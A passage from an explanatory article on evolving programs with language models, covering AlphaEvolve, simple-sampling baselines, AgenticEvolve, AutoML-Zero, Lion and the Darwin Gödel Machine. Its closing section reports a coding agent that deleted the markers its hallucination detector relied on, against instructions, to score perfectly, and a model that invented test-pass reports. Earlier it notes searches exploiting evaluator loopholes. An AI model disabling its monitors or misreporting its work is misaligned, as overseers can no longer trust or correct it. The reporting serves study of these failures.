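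In another, the score formed a sharp diagonal ridge, and improving it required changing two numbers together. More than 1% of all candidates were good enough, yet the search sometimes took half a million generations. When Stimpson replaced the ridge with a smooth hill, the search could again improve the score by changing one number at a time.

The same distinction could also matter for the 160-statement program. If it consisted of eight independent parts of 20 statements, each with its own test, the search could evolve them one at a time. Under Stimpson's assumptions, this would take fewer than a million generations instead of 10⁴⁰, but someone would first have to divide up the program and write the eight tests.

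## Evolution with a language model writing the changes

Stimpson's estimates are for a search that changes programs at random. In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model writes each changed program, and the rest of the loop stays much the same. Because the model was trained on human code, it tends to make edits that a programmer might make, and many more of its candidates run and do something sensible. Most of Stimpson's 10¹⁶⁰ possible programs are nonsense that such a model would almost never write.

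*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) includes an evolved program that shows why it helps to have a language model write the changes. During the search, the program gained weight decay, a standard technique for keeping the numbers in a calculation small. This took two edits in different parts of the file, one to define a weight-decay setting and one to use it. Using the setting without defining it would probably crash the program, and defining it without using it would do nothing, so random changes wouldn't improve the program's score until both edits were in place. A language model can write both at once because programmers normally write them together.

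The model can also edit ordinary Python, or Verilog, a language engineers use to describe chips. Users therefore no longer need a purpose-built language like Push.

### From simulated robots to AlphaEvolve

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had introduced novelty search, made an early attempt at this with four colleagues in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They used a model trained on code to mutate programs that build robots for Sodarace, a simulated contest in which two-dimensional robots of any shape cross varied terrain. The model had no earlier training on Sodarace. They argued that combining evolution with the model produced designs that neither ordinary mutation nor the model alone could approach.

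Google DeepMind (2023) then announced FunSearch, which applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes its use on the cap set problem, among others. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to choose as many of the 6,561 points as possible with no three on a line. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time, and the model wrote only the function that sets the order in which to try them.

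Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer checking the answer needs only about 131,000 lookups to confirm that none of these third points is in the set.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code it changes | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
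| Model answers per search | Millions | Thousands |
| One evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines if necessary |
| Language models | Small; larger ones did not help | The best available; better ones help |
| What the model sees | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores and background material |

When a search needs only thousands of candidates, much more computing is available to test each one. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible.

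### AlphaEvolve's loop

1. The user marks the blocks of a program that AlphaEvolve may change, and supplies a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The starting code has to be complete, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
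3. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and instructions. The user can add equations, papers or advice. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
4. A language model replies with a list of edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
5. The evaluator runs the changed program on easy tests first, and on harder ones only if it does well.
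6. The program and its scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

Two versions of Google's Gemini write the edits. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Flash, which is faster, supplies a wide range of ideas, and Pro, which is more powerful, supplies better ones.

Selection happens in the database, which combines two older methods. One, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program competes only with other short ones. The other divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, as the 64 processors did in Koza's filter runs.

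For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Ordinary numerical methods inside the evolved programs therefore do much of the searching. Programs that succeed early in a run tend to be good at making large gains from a poor start, while those that succeed later tend to be good at making small refinements.

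### Results that outsiders can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The saving is only 2%, but it compounds when a program divides a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then repeatedly divides each block the same way. Ten levels of division, enough for a matrix with about a million rows, would save 19% of the multiplications. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these do not work recursively on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve produced the program that found the new method through 15 successive mutations.

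AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. For example, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

Anyone can verify these results without trusting Google, because the team published the constructions and a computer can check the distances between all 175,528 pairs of spheres. The success rates are harder to verify, because they depend on which problems the team chose. The largest follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, covers 67 problems but isn't fully independent, because Wagner is an author of the AlphaEvolve paper, which acknowledges contributions from the other three.

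Better evidence comes from people who tried to beat the records. AlphaEvolve had raised the bound in a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers from 1.1446 to 1.1584. In 2025 the mathematicians Robert Gerbicz and Fan Zheng published further improvements. AlphaEvolve's result improved on the earlier literature but was well short of what was possible.

### Results inside Google

The claims about Google's own computers come from Google alone. The most informative one concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processors are idle, and those processors then go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

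−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 2.5 processors and 40 GB free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, and scores about −9. The first machine ranks higher, and its remaining processors and memory would be balanced. The second would have 36 GB of memory left but only half a processor.

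According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. They tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then confirmed the gain after deployment. They chose this approach over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug the formula. The search needed no theory of scheduling, but people can work out afterwards why the formula makes sense, which was not true of Thompson's tone discriminator.

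AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1% and implies that the kernel had taken up around 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for cutting matrices into tiles, so it could not introduce errors into the arithmetic. Gemini thus helped speed up its own training, but Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months.

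Their third example, a simplified circuit for one of Google's TPU chips, is weaker. The change removed unnecessary bits, and design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently.

Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) makes larger claims. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, writes that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The post also reports a 20% reduction in write amplification in Google's Spanner database, meaning the amount of data it writes to storage for each unit of data it is asked to save. According to the post, AlphaEvolve took two days to find new rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, where earlier work had taken people months.

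Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. The post gives the example of FM Logistic, which used it to improve its routes by 10.4% over an already optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 km of travel a year.

The post doesn't describe the circuit or say how much it saves, so readers can't tell how important the change was or whether it differs from the one in the 2025 paper. The post also omits the number of failed attempts, and Google has a product to sell. The scheduling and kernel results are more credible because the 2025 paper explains how the team measured them. A gain of about 1% in a system engineers have already tuned is also easy to believe.

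### What AlphaEvolve's own tests show

AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model, an automatic evaluator, expert advice and an evolutionary database, so we can't tell from its successes alone how much the evolution contributed. Novikov and colleagues tried removing some of these parts on two problems, matrix multiplication and the arrangement of touching spheres. To remove evolution, they gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier results. In a second version, they removed the background material from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small model, leaving out the evolving instructions, and allowing changes to just one part of the program.

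They report that every part made a significant difference, based on averages of three runs. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helped with these two problems. But the team tested no version that removed only the islands or only the MAP-Elites cells. They also didn't test a much simpler search that keeps one program and replaces it whenever the model writes a better one.

### Simple sampling against ShinkaEvolve

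*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. It resembles AlphaEvolve, with islands, an archive of programs and several language models. Risi works at Sakana, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so the test was not hostile to the system.

The first simple method, independent sampling, sends the model the same request many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, asks for 20 programs in each round. After the first round, it also shows the model three random programs from the previous round that ran without errors, along with their scores. It starts over after ten rounds. Both methods use the scores to pick the winner at the end, but not to choose which programs to build on.

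Gideoni and colleagues budgeted $20 per method for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. For ShinkaEvolve, this paid for 500 to 800 rounds, at 2.5 to 4 cents each. At that price, the 21 million evaluations for Koza's low-pass filter would have cost more than $500,000, so a search that uses a language model has to succeed with far fewer candidates.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
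| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
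| Spacing of 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Triangles among 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling did better, with four wins, two ties and three losses. But ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so four wins against three losses could easily be luck. Overall, ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery had no clear advantage over a method that fits in a single file of code.

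The sphere problem is a reason not to conclude more from these results. None of the $20 searches came close to 593 or the older record of 592. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and its own tests showed that evolution helped on this problem. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models usually answer it by writing out a construction directly, and at first do not extend the known ones.

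The simple methods also did well on other kinds of problem. When each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard planning and packing problems. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for data-science competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two. The model's programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step in which the model fixed its errors.

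Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), however, found that the details of an elaborate system can matter. Their open-source system, CodeEvolve (separate from Salesforce's system of the same name), beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But this comparison was between elaborate systems, so it doesn't show whether a simple one would have done as well.

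### How people state the problem

The methods tied or nearly tied on several of the nine problems, which suggests that they had reached the best answer the set-up allowed. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, which concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. The standard set-up builds the function from a few polynomials and lets the search choose three coefficients. AlphaEvolve had used this set-up to lower the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

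Gideoni and colleagues allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Changing the set-up improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. They also restricted the set-up of the circle-packing problem by capping the radius of the circles at 0.1, and all three methods got stuck at the same lower total, 2.514.

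The wording of the prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles includes advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. With this prompt it reached its best result in all three runs, but with a plain description it did so in only one of three. The same advice made both simple methods worse, perhaps because it addresses mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If each system uses its own prompt, a comparison may therefore reflect differences between the prompts as much as differences between the systems.

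### Selecting scaffolds by luck

Noisy test scores create a different problem. Gideoni and colleagues compared ways of searching for a scaffold, the ordinary code that decides how to prompt a language model and how to use its answers. The scaffolds had to help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question.

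The searches scored each scaffold by running it three times on the 30 questions from 2024. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the questions from 2025. The winners from ShinkaEvolve, from an earlier system called ADAS and from independent sampling all scored more than 10 percentage points lower. They also did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The majority vote's score fell too, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder, but only by about 5 points.

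Luck can explain most of the remaining difference. Based on Gideoni and colleagues' figures, an ordinary scaffold's score after three runs has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the luckiest would score about 5 points above its true level on average, and the search would choose it. Testing more scaffolds increases this overestimate, because the top score in a larger group is likely to include more luck.

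The remedy is to retest the most promising fifth of the scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing a winner. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners. It did about as well as the simple method of taking a majority vote of ten.

### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, think Gideoni and colleagues simplified too much. They object that the two simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. Their method, Hill Sampling, keeps the best program so far and asks the model for 64 or 512 separate edits of it. The best of the new programs replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. Miller's followers use nearly the same rule to evolve wiring graphs, but in Hill Sampling a language model makes the mutations.

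Hill Sampling used fairly small, freely available models. On circle packing it reached 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, after 14 rounds of 512 programs. On Erdős's problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380898, compared with 0.380923, after 70 rounds. Each took at most 12 hours on eight graphics processors. These margins are below 0.01%, but even a tiny improvement counts when the goal is a mathematical record. On sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling reached 1.1095, worse than the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues got from independent sampling with a stronger model.

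Beck and colleagues also ran independent sampling with the same models and the same number of answers. Hill Sampling was clearly better on circle packing and found the best single result on Erdős's problem. The two methods did not differ significantly on the sets.

A simple calculation suggests why this would vary. Suppose a record needs five separate ideas, each of which appears in a tenth of the model's answers. Independent sampling would need about 100,000 answers to get all five together. A search that keeps each gain would need about 50 at most, if each idea improves the score by itself. If the model can write a good enough program in one attempt, keeping the best earlier program saves few answers.

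Beck and colleagues tried adding many features of larger systems on Erdős's problem: keeping several top programs, favouring varied ones, dividing the population into groups, and showing the model the output of its programs. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. They ran each method only three times in their main comparisons, so they could have missed a small benefit. But the two teams agree that most of the features added in larger systems are unnecessary on problems like these, and disagree mainly about whether to select programs by score.

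Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work by George Tsoukalas and others, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems. Each experiment in that comparison cost hundreds of dollars, so the $20 results are less likely to be an effect of small budgets. Several of AlphaEvolve's developers took part in the comparison.

### Letting the model run experiments

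In all these systems, the model writes a program, which is then scored. In *AgenticEvolve*, by Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), each island is one long conversation with a language model, which can first investigate by writing and running up to ten test scripts before it submits a program for scoring. For comparison, they ran the same system without the scripts, and also ran OpenEvolve.

One task was to pack items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. The table shows how many more bins the final programs used than a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs.

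| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

The gains carried over to a standard set of problems that the search had not used. AgenticEvolve's programs used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the minimum on these problems, compared with 5.3% for the rule FunSearch found.

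The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. In one run, the model began by measuring where this rule wastes space, and found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount of room would eventually waste, turned the estimates into a new rule and tuned that rule on test cases it had generated itself. Its first submission cut the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%. This is close to how Turing imagined an experimenter working, by tracing a weakness before choosing a change.

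The experiments made a run several times as expensive, though the average cost never exceeded $4.50. For the same money, AgenticEvolve beat OpenEvolve with two of the three models and roughly tied with it on the third. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a factory, the version without experiments improved more per dollar at first.

Peng and colleagues also tested the system on 12 problems that ask for the formula behind a set of data. PySR, a conventional genetic programming system, recovered the right structure for one. AgenticEvolve did so for 11, and its version without experiments did so for six. Each system tried each problem only once, but a gap of 11 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

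One of the formulas contained a wave of unknown frequency. The fitting routine kept converging on a wrong frequency, so even a candidate with the right structure scored badly. The model therefore scanned many frequencies itself, and its first submission was correct on two of its three islands. When it couldn't run experiments, the system had to submit frequencies one at a time and reached the right one at submission 107.

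This is good evidence that experiments help, because the two versions were otherwise identical. It is little evidence about the value of islands and archives, because both versions had them. But the version without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either the bins or the factory, although the two organise their searches quite differently. This fits the finding that the details of selection matter less than their designers assumed.

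### What people still supply

A user of AlphaEvolve has to write a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and scores that would lead the search to valid answers. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns software that computes on encrypted data, a programmer likewise starts by providing expert instructions, example code and an evaluator. For the original mathematical results, Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested many of the problems and advised on how to state them.

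A poor starting program can hold back the whole search. Beck and colleagues partly blame theirs for a weak result on sums and differences of sets. It searched only whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. When they removed that program, mentioned the sparse sets in the prompt and used a different model, they reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

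Evaluators still have loopholes. Beck and colleagues had to add checks on the type and value of each answer after their searches found ways to get credit without solving the problem. Some earlier records for circle packing relied on a tolerance that let the circles overlap very slightly. Those records were easy to correct because the rules of the problem are exact.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes work that depends on experiments nobody can simulate or automate. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, but its developers have not optimised it for this. A search guided by such a grader would favour programs that the grader overrates, just as the scaffold searches favoured programs that scored well by luck. Repeating the test would not remove an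 error that the grader makes every time.

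## Experiments on evolving the software of AI systems

The software of an AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent has five main parts, and developers normally make each in a different way.

| Part | What it is | How developers usually make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that a network learns in training | Gradient descent on huge data sets, then fine-tuning, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers |
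| Learning algorithm | The rule that adjusts the weights | Researchers design it by hand |
| Network design | The layers and how they connect | Researchers design it by hand; most language models use the transformer |
| Low-level code | The routines that run the arithmetic on a particular chip | Engineers and compilers, with growing help from language models |
| Scaffold | The ordinary code around the model | Engineers, with growing help from language models |

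Evolution has had its clearest practical success in low-level code, where AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. Results for other parts of AI systems' software are more mixed.

### Network designs

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved networks that recognise objects in photographs. They used tournament selection but removed the oldest design in each round, whatever its score. A design that scored well through one lucky training run was therefore soon removed, and its line survived only if its descendants also did well when trained.

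The result, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to beat human designs. A larger version set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In a controlled comparison on the same hardware, evolution got good results sooner than a reinforcement learning method.

Searches of this kind usually choose only the structure of a small block of expert-designed layers, and copies of the block are then stacked in a fixed pattern. Almost any design such a search can produce is fairly good. Several groups, including Li and Talwalkar (2019) in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared sophisticated methods with random search on the same set of possible designs. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), summarizing these comparisons in *AutoML-Zero*, report that the sophisticated methods were often only marginally better.

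Li and Talwalkar also found that none of the recent publications they checked was exactly reproducible, because even those that released code left out the random seeds. Most publications reported only the best network found, presumably from a single search. AmoebaNet's accuracy is real, but the people who designed the layers and the stacking pattern probably deserve much of the credit.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

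In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues removed the expert-designed parts and gave the search 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and drawing random values. They left out derivatives so that any gradient computation would have to evolve from these operations.

Each candidate was a program with three functions. "Setup" prepared the memory, "Predict" produced an answer for an example, and "Learn" received the right answer and could change the memory. The computer ran Predict and Learn in turn on the training examples, then scored the candidate by running Predict alone on new examples. Evolution therefore had to find a short program that would find the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

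Even for the easy task of fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ did as well as the standard method, although Real and colleagues had fixed the program's length and supplied only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks, much as it did in Stimpson's sorting experiments.

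The team then generated data with small two-layer networks and evolved programs to match those networks. When a program had to match only one network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When it had to match up to 100 networks, one program could not contain all the weights, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. The whole program has 14 instructions. One of its two weight updates is approximate because it uses whether each hidden unit is active but ignores how strongly. The team had again supplied only the operations that such a network needs, which made the rediscovery easier than it would have been with a wider set of operations.

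A more open experiment started from empty programs and used almost the full list of operations. The task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny images from the CIFAR-10 collection. Each search used 10,000 processes and typically lasted five days. One processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second, which implies between 9 trillion and 43 trillion candidates in a search, compared with 21 million for Koza's low-pass filter. Many of the candidates were duplicates, or did so badly that the computer stopped testing them early.

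In 13 of 20 searches, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on unseen pairs of objects. The best evolved algorithm scored 84.06% on the original images, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The comparison was fair because Real and colleagues used as much computing to tune the two standard methods as they had to discover and tune the evolved algorithm. The best algorithm used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

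Repeated runs with controls showed that evolution adapted its algorithms to the task. When the team shortened the training, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 with longer training. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which discourages memorisation, while none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

These algorithms were still far worse than the best human-designed ones. The format could not express convolution, a basic technique in image recognition, and evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. The evolved programs also took a lot of work to understand and reuse. For example, a program might calculate its learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value, and a researcher would have to find and replace that line before the program worked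 well on other tasks.

### The Lion optimizer

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a method that people could use at full scale. They evolved only the optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Ordinary code calculated the gradients, and the search started from AdamW, a standard human-designed optimizer.

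Starting from AdamW helped, because a random search of more than 2 million programs found nothing as good. Being able to change AdamW's instructions also helped, as a search that could change only AdamW's numerical constants did worse than the full search, even with four times the computing power.

Each search ran for about three days on 100 of Google's TPU chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The computer detected and skipped programs equivalent to earlier ones, which left 20,000 to 30,000 to test. By the end, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect. Chen and colleagues had deliberately allowed such statements because a mutation could change only one statement and a useful change might need several. The unused gate in the exclusive-or example had the same role.

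The winning program was messy even after the computer removed the statements that had no effect. Chen and colleagues then simplified it from 12 statements to 6 and called the result Lion.

| Evolved program | Lion |
| --- | --- |
| Limits the size of the gradient, then takes its arcsine | Leaves this out |
| Blends the gradient with a running average of past gradients, 10.1% to 89.9% | Blends them 10% to 90% |
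| Squares the blend, takes the square root and divides the blend by the result | Takes the sign of the blend, +1 or −1, which is the same thing |
| Updates the running average in two steps that amount to 0.3% new gradient and 99.7% old average | Updates it in one step, with 1% and 99% |
| Calculates a hyperbolic cosine that nothing uses | Leaves this out |
| Fixes the learning rate's scale and the strength of weight decay | Lets the user choose them |

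Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to decide the direction. It keeps one running average where AdamW keeps two, so it needs less memory. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced the computing needed to train some image classifiers by up to a factor of five. Google also used it in production to predict clicks on search advertisements. But its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language data sets, and it was smaller when each training step used few examples.

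*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, combined with parts of the older Adam method. This is mild evidence that the sign rule is useful in general. The training runs lasted only 500 steps, so the optimizer might not do as well in longer runs.

Lion is probably the best example of evolution improving a learning algorithm that people use. The search found a combination that experts had not adopted, and people then shortened it enough to understand. Lion was also a fairly small change to a method that already worked.

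### Weights

Researchers have evolved the weights of small networks since the late 1980s, an approach called neuroevolution. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which begins with very small networks and adds neurons and connections as it evolves the weights. In 2017 a group at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

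An evolution strategy keeps one main set of weights. In each round it makes many copies, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy and scores them all. It then changes the main weights according to

new weights = old weights + a × (average of score × noise)

where a sets the size of the step. Suppose there is just one weight. A copy with the weight raised by 0.1 scores 5, and a copy with it lowered by 0.1 scores 3. The average of score × noise is (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.1, which is positive, so the weight goes up. Averaged over enough copies, the step points roughly along the gradient, although the computer never calculates a gradient.

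According to the calculation in the theory section, a random change to a billion weights typically affects the score about 1/32,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Most researchers therefore assumed that the method could not work for large language models.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They report the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, and consider the method a viable alternative to reinforcement learning.

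Evolution strategies are at less of a disadvantage in fine-tuning than in the first stage of training, which makes this result less surprising than it sounds. In the first stage, the model predicts each next word of a text, and every word gives an exact gradient. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and gets a score at the end, often just right or wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore has to estimate the gradient from noisy scores, as evolution strategies do. Fine-tuning also starts from weights that gradient descent has already made good, and many small changes to those weights may help with a given task. The result supports using evolution to adjust a trained model, but it is little evidence that evolution could train one from random weights.

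### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

In the early 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold written in Python. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits the scaffold:

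1. The system picks a parent from an archive that begins with one simple agent.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

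An agent that solves a share s of its tasks and already has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children gets 0.05. The system is therefore more likely to pick good agents with few children, but it can pick any agent.

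Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 new agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, the share solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best human-built open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model.

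The improvements were sensible but ordinary. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also retried when a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and had a model choose the best of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple, so part of the gain came from adding features that human-built agents already had.

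They also tested versions with parts removed, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

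When the first agent wrote all the changes, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain did not depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The other 11 points may have, but the full system also cost more than twice as much to run. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the gaps on that benchmark.

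The archive seems to have helped too, whereas Beck and colleagues found no significant benefit from keeping several programs in their mathematical searches, possibly because the scores here are noisier. An agent whose true success rate is 40% will often score six percentage points too high or too low on 60 tasks, so the agent with the top score may just be lucky.

Luck probably also raised some of the reported scores. The 38.0% score on Polyglot came from 50 tasks that the search had used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, while the first agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2%.

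The evidence on whether the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. But their Polyglot scaffold, which they evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the two Claude models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 of its harder problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). These flaws affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between the first and last agents, because both agents used the same tasks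 and model.

### An agent that disabled its own detector

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a command and its result, including reports that all the tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, they had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use.

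One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67, so a search that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the agent that removed the markers.

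Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the agents could still edit the log that the detector relied on. A safer design would have recorded tool use outside the code that the agents could change.

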